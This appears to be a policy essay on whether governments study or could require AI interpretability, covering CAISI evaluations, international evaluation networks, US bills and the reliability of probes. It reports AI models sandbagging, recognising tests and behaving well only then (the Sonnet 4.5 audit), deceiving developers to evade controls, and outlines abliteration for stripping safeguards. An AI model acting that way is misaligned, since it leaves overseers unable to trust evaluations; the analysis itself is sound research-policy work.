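CAISI's main measure of a model's ability comes from the statistics of school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the θs and δs to the results of many models on many tasks, then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

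In CAISI's (2026) evaluation on nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Using only black-box tests, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared to be about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public.

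However, θ depends only on a model's answers, so a sandbagging model would look like a weaker one, as happened with the black-box methods in the UK institute's study.

#### A white-box attack that CAISI did not try

The GLM-5.2 assessment also covers safeguards. CAISI sent the model 30 malicious requests about hacking, with and without publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without any openly malicious purpose.

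CAISI warns that these results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also use "abliteration", a white-box method that grew out of interpretability research. It finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the model. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 altered in this way, so its figures are a lower bound on the danger.

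A test would have shown how much of an open model's hacking ability remains after its safeguards are removed, which matters to anyone defending a network against the model. This is true even though, as CAISI can reasonably answer, everyone already knows that the safeguards can be removed.

White-box methods could also have added to CAISI's work on censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when answering in Chinese and 7% in English. A researcher could examine the activations to see whether the model represents a different answer internally when it repeats a talking point in Chinese, which the scores don't measure. The result might matter to a buyer, because a model that withholds information would be easier to correct than one that never learned it.

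CAISI does not explain its choice of methods, but it probably wanted to compare American and Chinese models on the same scale. It tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by sending them queries over the internet, so only black-box tests allow that comparison. The American companies do give CAISI more access than ordinary customers get. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it measured some of their models' abilities on versions without the usual system-level safeguards. CAISI may also have done white-box work that it hasn't published.

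### CAISSI and the end of publication

In 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's current mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still has nothing on interpretability.

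The centre's circumstances have changed more than its mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from 8 November, reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped.

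For interpretability, the fact that CAISI stopped publishing may matter more than how its mission is worded. If CAISI began to examine models' internals, outside researchers might never learn what it found or be able to check the findings.

Some work has still come out through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. Its 600 chemistry questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, which its research lead, Madhu Sehwag, called the most surprising result. White-box researchers could check whether a model's internal sign of danger affects its decision to answer, which the benchmark does not test.

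NIST also runs a consortium of companies and universities, which had grown to about 280 members when NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the subjects of its six new task groups, which include testing, documentation, and chemical and biological security, but not interpretability. The centre's clearest link to interpretability is its part in AI Forge, which comes from the Action Plan rather than the centre's own mission text.

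### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members adopted a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For the guidance priority, they planned to develop shared approaches to "interpreting tests" of advanced systems.

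Similarly, in the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), another text from the same meeting, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote that transparency helps to make risk assessments "evidence-based, interpretable, and consistent". Here "interpretable" describes the assessment, which is a third use of the word, after the researchers' and NIST's. An assessment can be interpretable in this sense even if nobody understands the model being assessed.

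The network piloted joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. Using only its answers, the members assessed the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the discussions and lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should set clear objectives and consider different languages,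 but disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. Neither list includes the study of model internals.

#### The guidance of July 2026

The network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK institute's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), opens by saying that trust in AI depends on a shared understanding of "why AI systems behave as they do", which is close to a definition of interpretability. But the work it describes is about choosing benchmarks, getting a model's best performance and keeping good records.

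NAAIMES's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. The members list six kinds of evaluation that they left out, such as attacks on a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps its users. White-box evaluation is not on the list. The word "interpretability" appears once in the guidance's main steps, in a warning that badly organised test runs make results harder to interpret.

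The members come closest to addressing interpretability when they discuss models that behave differently because they have detected a test. Evaluators can search the chain of thought for signs of this, but NAAIMES cautions that a model may detect the test without mentioning it there, and describes measuring this as "an open line of research". Much of that research is interpretability work. At least one member, the UK, already funds some of it through its Alignment Project, which supports the Tübingen project.

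A footnote in the guidance also refers evaluators to Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for its rules on valid and reproducible evaluations. The same appendix contains a commitment to give evaluators access to activations and gradients, as appropriate, but the network doesn't mention it. The omission makes sense in a guide for evaluators who usually get only a model's answers, but an evaluator who learned from this guide wouldn't know they could ask for more access.

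### What the experts wrote

#### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosted a conference in April 2025 where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed what AI safety researchers should work on. They came from universities, leading AI companies and several state institutes, and included Americans and Chinese. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May. Its planning committee included Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan.

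The Consensus divides research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. Interpretability appears as a set of methods that could help with all three. An assessor might use a probe to look for hidden abilities, a developer might use the same probe to check whether training had removed them, and an operator might leave it running as an alarm. The Consensus presents interpretability as a subject for research and does not suggest that governments can already rely on it.

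They also argued that rivals can gain from sharing some safety research, as competing aircraft makers do. This argument applies less well to interpretability than it seems to. A company gains if its competitors' models are less likely to deceive people, but knowledge of a model's internals can also help a competitor improve its product or, as abliteration shows, help a criminal remove a model's safeguards.

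#### The International AI Safety Reports

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a scientific report on the most advanced AI. Bengio chaired it. The UK provided the secretariat, and its science and technology department, DSIT, said the UK would keep doing so until the report had a long-term international home.

The report resembles a review of the scientific literature, written to inform policy. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) credits the text to independent experts. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content. A government that nominated an adviser has therefore not endorsed every judgement in the report.

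In the interim version of May 2024, the experts wrote that developers understood little about how their models worked and that interpretability techniques could help, but that the research was "nascent". In the full report of January 2025, they acknowledged recent progress but still called the research nascent. They also wrote that not understanding a model makes it harder to predict how it will misbehave, and harder to explain and fix the problem afterwards. Six months later, the Action Plan made much the same argument for interpretability research, without citing the report.

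The second report appeared in February 2026. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the more than 100 independent experts who guided the report. Harry Booth of *Time* reported on the day of its release that the United States had withheld its support.

The experts' view of the tools changed less between the two reports than their view of the problem. In 2026 they still considered the inner workings of models poorly understood, but they also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This strengthens the usual case for white-box methods but does not make them more reliable, and the experts did not propose them as a replacement for testing.

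The cautious view of interpretability shared by these documents is weaker evidence than it might appear, because it partly reflects the views of the same people. Bengio chaired both reports, helped plan the Singapore conference and helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and many other researchers took part in more than one of them.

### Who adopted what

The table separates the texts that government bodies issued in their own name from those that experts wrote for them.

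| Text | Who wrote it | What governments did | What it contains on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's mission statement and joint statement, 2024 | Member institutes | Adopted them | Interpreting tests and risk assessments |
| Network's guidance, 2026 | Member institutes | Issued it through the network | Interpretability of test results |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Conference participants | Singapore hosted them; no government had to adopt the text | Methods that need more research |
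| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Independent experts | Asked for the report and nominated advisers | Some progress, but still "nascent" |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Independent experts | Nominated advisers; the United States withheld support | Models still poorly understood, and tests less dependable |

The word "interpretability" appears in the researchers' sense only in the expert texts. Governments did not have to agree with those texts, which probably made it easier for the experts to be frank about how little anyone understands. A statement that ten governments sign must be acceptable to all of them, and they can agree on careful testing more easily than on a research programme that one of them might have to fund.

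### Duties and money

None of these texts binds an AI company, and no authority can punish anyone for not following them. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. The joint statement hardly binds the network's members either, because they kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments. The guidance lists things that evaluators "should" do, and the two groups of experts could only make recommendations.

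Funding is limited. CAISI receives $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. The Alignment Project alone has awarded more than three times CAISI's annual funding, though its grants run for longer than a year. When the network began, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million in research funding from members and others, but the money was for work on synthetic content, such as ways of detecting AI-generated images. The Singapore Consensus and the safety reports came with no grants.

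Judged by the four questions, the expert documents are aspirations. The American mission texts since June 2025 do not qualify even as aspirations, because they never state that interpretability matters. The network's statements and guidance do not state it either, unless the remark about why AI systems behave as they do counts.

The network has not yet dealt with model internals, but its next guidance could. AISI reports that the members will give particular attention to what AI agents can do. Evaluators can learn a good deal about an agent from the record of its actions. The network's Singaporean member suggested this when it proposed measuring how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. The guidance would cover model internals if it also advised evaluators on when to ask for activations.

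## Whether interpretability could become a legal requirement

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state laws on advanced AI, from California and New York, require a company to study its models' internal computations. The best-known proposals for going beyond research funding are also cautious. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability. The main objection to requiring more is that interpretability methods are unreliable.

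### A preference in government purchasing

FAS would apply its preference mainly to high-stakes uses, such as national security missions. An agency would count not knowing how a system works internally as part of its cost. Suppose a military hospital is choosing between two models that rank patients by urgency. The first costs $10 million and the second $9 million, but engineers can trace much more of the first model's reasoning. If the hospital adds $1 million to the first bid and $3 million to the second for the risk of unforeseeable failures, the first bid becomes the lower one, at $11 million compared with $12 million.

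It is difficult to derive the $1 million and $3 million figures. FAS concedes that agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, which is hard at present. It expects that the research it wants the government to fund would help. It also suggests that NIST could start work on standard metrics, though it admits this may be premature.

An agency that relied on one existing interpretability metric might rate a model that had learned nothing as highly as one that worked. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, often have a language model describe the features and then score how well the descriptions fit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares the scores for trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with the scores for versions whose weights are random,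 and finds them similar in many settings. The paper recommends routine comparisons with random models, which would be a sensible minimum for any metric used to award a contract. Losing bidders can challenge federal awards, and they would probably cite this paper if an agency had relied on the score alone.

For some purchases, an agency doesn't need a precise ranking of how interpretable the models are. A benefits model that adds up a few readable subscores is easier to follow than a neural network, so an agency could prefer it today if the two were equally accurate. This doesn't help with large general-purpose models, which are FAS's main concern, because no bidder can offer a readable version of one.

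The Trump administration has so far used its buying power to pursue ideological neutrality rather than interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* calls that standard vague and suggests that the government pursue transparency and explainability instead, to prevent unintended bias.

### Amodei's case for disclosure

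In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set the goal of an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. He wrote that he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei nevertheless opposed legally requiring companies to perform these scans, "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what they should have to do. He wanted governments to require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones were behaving responsibly.

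Anthropic would benefit from this rule because it has invested heavily in interpretability, and Amodei wrote that it would try to turn the research into a commercial advantage. That interest is a reason to examine his proposal closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. FAS points out a more practical weakness, that disclosure might not let anyone rank the companies' efforts. One company could publish forty pages on experiments that changed nothing, while another could report in a paragraph that a single probe had delayed a release.

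His objection to a mandate is also temporary. If Anthropic meets its 2027 goal and outsiders can confirm it, lawmakers will have a much better idea of what to require.

Amodei also described opacity as a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage decisions. This overstates the barrier in the United States, where the lending rule requires only that lenders give accurate reasons for their decisions.

### Audits and access in Congress

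Several bills in Congress would replace voluntary arrangements with legal duties on audits, disclosure and government access. No bill that would require interpretability tests has attracted much attention.

The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose information about them and obtain a form of third-party audit. Members of both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later introduced one part as a separate bill on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The definition of catastrophic risk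 in that bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), closely follows the one in California's law and includes a model evading its developer's control.

As with the Accord, the value of these audits for interpretability would depend on whether auditors had to judge how well a company's controls work or only check whether it followed its own procedures.

Two Senate proposals would give the government a direct role before AI models are released. The Secure AI Act would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to advanced models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing a model, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric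 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government scientists could use white-box methods under either proposal if their access included the weights or activations.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act responds to a problem that interpretability researchers study. In its March 2026 announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) objects that "black box" models don't give consumers the tools to understand a particular response. The proposed remedy is information about how companies train, test and operate their models. This could help a customer choose between models, but knowing what data a company used will rarely explain why its model gave a particular answer.

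### What California and New York require

The word "interpretability" doesn't appear in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, or in the operative sections of New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in its final form on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and impose the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

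These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires them to comply with their own framework, so a company can create a legal duty for itself by what it writes there.

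For example, a developer might write in its framework that it will examine every new model's activations for signs of deception before release. If it skipped the test, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. The developer could have avoided this risk by writing that its methods "may include" interpretability, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The developer could also delete the promise, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

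The rules on incidents create a similar problem. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. California requires the report within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident. Monitoring a model's internals makes a company more likely to discover an incident and have to report it, and the 15-day period may never begin if a company doesn't look for incidents.

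Both states also require a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer can include these summaries in a system card, the technical report that companies often publish with a new model. A system card could satisfy this requirement with black-box results alone.

New York has the more promising clause for interpretability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask developers which white-box methods they tried and what they found, which is close to what Amodei proposed. The clause would be a weaker basis for ordering a company to run a particular test, because it concerns reporting and publication.

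Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the "nascent" industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis of that version. New York's final act omits an audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

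### Are the methods reliable enough to require?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has had more attention than its results justify. The essay is about research priorities, but its evidence also matters to anyone drafting a law. They say that because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out nearly everything. It will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

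They also describe several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to different kinds. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components performed worse.

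A safety test doesn't need to explain a whole model, however. A probe for deception could be useful even if nobody understood how the model does arithmetic. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which also examines a model's internals. Their argument is therefore strong against a law that requires companies to trace individual circuits, but weaker against one that requires some examination of internals. The point about rare cases applies to both kinds of law, since a probe can miss an unusual kind of lie.

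#### DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published more direct evidence. They compared sparse autoencoders, then the field's most popular tool, with simpler methods on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested each detector on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data.

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

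In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni et al. (2025) similarly could not consistently beat simple methods by adding autoencoders to them.

Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority but still saw some use for autoencoders. These had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have appeared to recognise harm when it had only learned to spot brackets.

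If lawmakers had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, companies would have had to use the worse tool for this job. The better tool, a probe, was also a white-box method and needed little compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Probes pose a difficulty for regulators because they learn from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had about 4,000 labelled prompts for training, but nobody has thousands of confirmed examples of an advanced model scheming of its own accord.

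#### Proving that nothing is there

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Neel Nanda, 2025) argues that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of "highly reliable". Part of the problem is that researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it.

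In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. The first reply may be right in principle, but no regulator could base a rule on it today.

Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect methods. A white-box test of a model's internals and a black-box test of its behaviour may fail for different reasons, so a deceptive model would be less likely to pass both. He wasn't writing about legal mandates, but his argument counts against any rule that would accept a pass on either test as proof of safety.

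Another reader doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. This is a serious problem for regulators. An agency that blocked a release because of a pattern in a model's activations might have to defend the decision in court, where a record of the model sabotaging a task would be far more convincing.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 are the best argument for examining a model's internals. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at DeepMind published that December, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

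Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. Subtracting it during the tests partly suppressed this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The account is more persuasive because it comes from a rival company's researchers, who were then lowering their own expectations of interpretability. It is also evidence against part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, since Anthropic found the problem with only a partial understanding of the model. But the 8% figure could be too low, because the steering didn't remove all of the model's awareness, or too high, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects. The case is also more than a year old, and a method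 that worked on Sonnet 4.5 may not work on much more capable models.

### What a failed test would tell a regulator

Suppose a regulator requires every developer to run a white-box test for a hidden fault, such as a tendency to sabotage work when nobody is watching. Assume 5% of models have the fault, and the test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of sound models. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 models.

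| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound models | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

The share of flagged models that are faulty is 80/175, or about 46%. The same calculation with percentages is:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 0.46

If a regulator banned every flagged model, most of the bans would be mistaken because, as with the deception probe's false alarms, sound cases far outnumber faulty ones. The test is still useful because a flag raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 46%, which is ample reason to delay a release and investigate. A pass lowers the chance to 20/1,825, or about 1.1%, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the model is sound.

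The regulator could require a second test for flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 64 of the 80 faulty models and about 5 of the 95 sound ones. About 93% of the models that failed both tests would then be faulty. But 36 of the original 100 faulty models would not be banned, because the first test would miss 20 and the second would miss 16. If both tests were probes trained on the same examples, they would probably make the same mistakes, so the second would add little. Nanda's advice to combine different kinds of method addresses this problem.

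All of this depends on knowing the error rates. If the test wrongly flagged 15% of sound models instead of 5%, it would flag 285 of them, and only 80 of 365 flags, or 22%, would be correct. The regulator could not tell from an individual flag which error rate applied.

To measure the rates, researchers need models that they know to be faulty or sound. They can plant faults, as the UK institute's researchers did in their sandbagging study, though here too the planted faults may not resemble accidental ones. They also need many models. If a test catches 80% of 100 faulty models, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With five faulty models, it would be about 18 points. Regulators could instead learn the rates from models after release, but this would be slow. If one in 20 advanced models were faulty, a regulator that saw 20 a year would expect to see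 one faulty model a year, and might not recognise it.

### Three ways to write the rule

A legislature could require a method, a disclosure or a result. The sample wording in the table is invented.

| Type of rule | Sample wording | What an official can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | "The developer shall test each model's activations with a sparse autoencoder." | Whether the developer ran the test | The method may be poor or soon out of date |
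| Disclosure | "The developer shall publish which white-box tests it ran, their results and their known error rates." | Whether the report exists and matches internal records | "We ran none" would comply |
| Result | "The developer shall show that the model behaves no worse when it does not detect a test." | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Nobody may have a reliable way to show it |

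The first rule, which would require companies to use listed methods, is the easiest to enforce but currently the hardest to justify. DeepMind's results show how quickly a favoured method can lose support. A legislature could let a standards body update the list, but companies would still have an incentive to do no more than run the listed test and file the output.

The result rule leaves the choice of method to the people who know the model best. American lending law takes the same approach, requiring a bank to give accurate reasons but letting it choose how to find them. The EU's state-of-the-art standard for evaluations also avoids naming a method, though it judges the quality of the tests more than the outcome. The danger is that the legislature defines the result poorly. If a rule had allowed misaligned behaviour in no more than 1% of standard tests, Sonnet 4.5 would have passed with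 0%, without anyone examining its internals. The sample wording avoids that mistake, but it requires a result that Anthropic's steering could only partly demonstrate. If officials enforced it strictly, they might have to block every advanced model.

A disclosure requirement fits the present evidence best. It doesn't require lawmakers to pick a winning method or companies to prove what they can't, and a company with no white-box tests to report would have to say so publicly. Officials would need some way to catch misleading reports. Two provisions of SB 53 could serve as models. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations.

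The disclosure would have to include error rates to be of much use. A company's report that its probe found no deception means little unless the company also reports how many planted deceptions the probe missed and how many honest models it flagged. New York's new office could ask for those figures once the state's law takes effect in January 2027. After several years of these reports, legislators could require particular test results for the few faults that tests had proved able to find.
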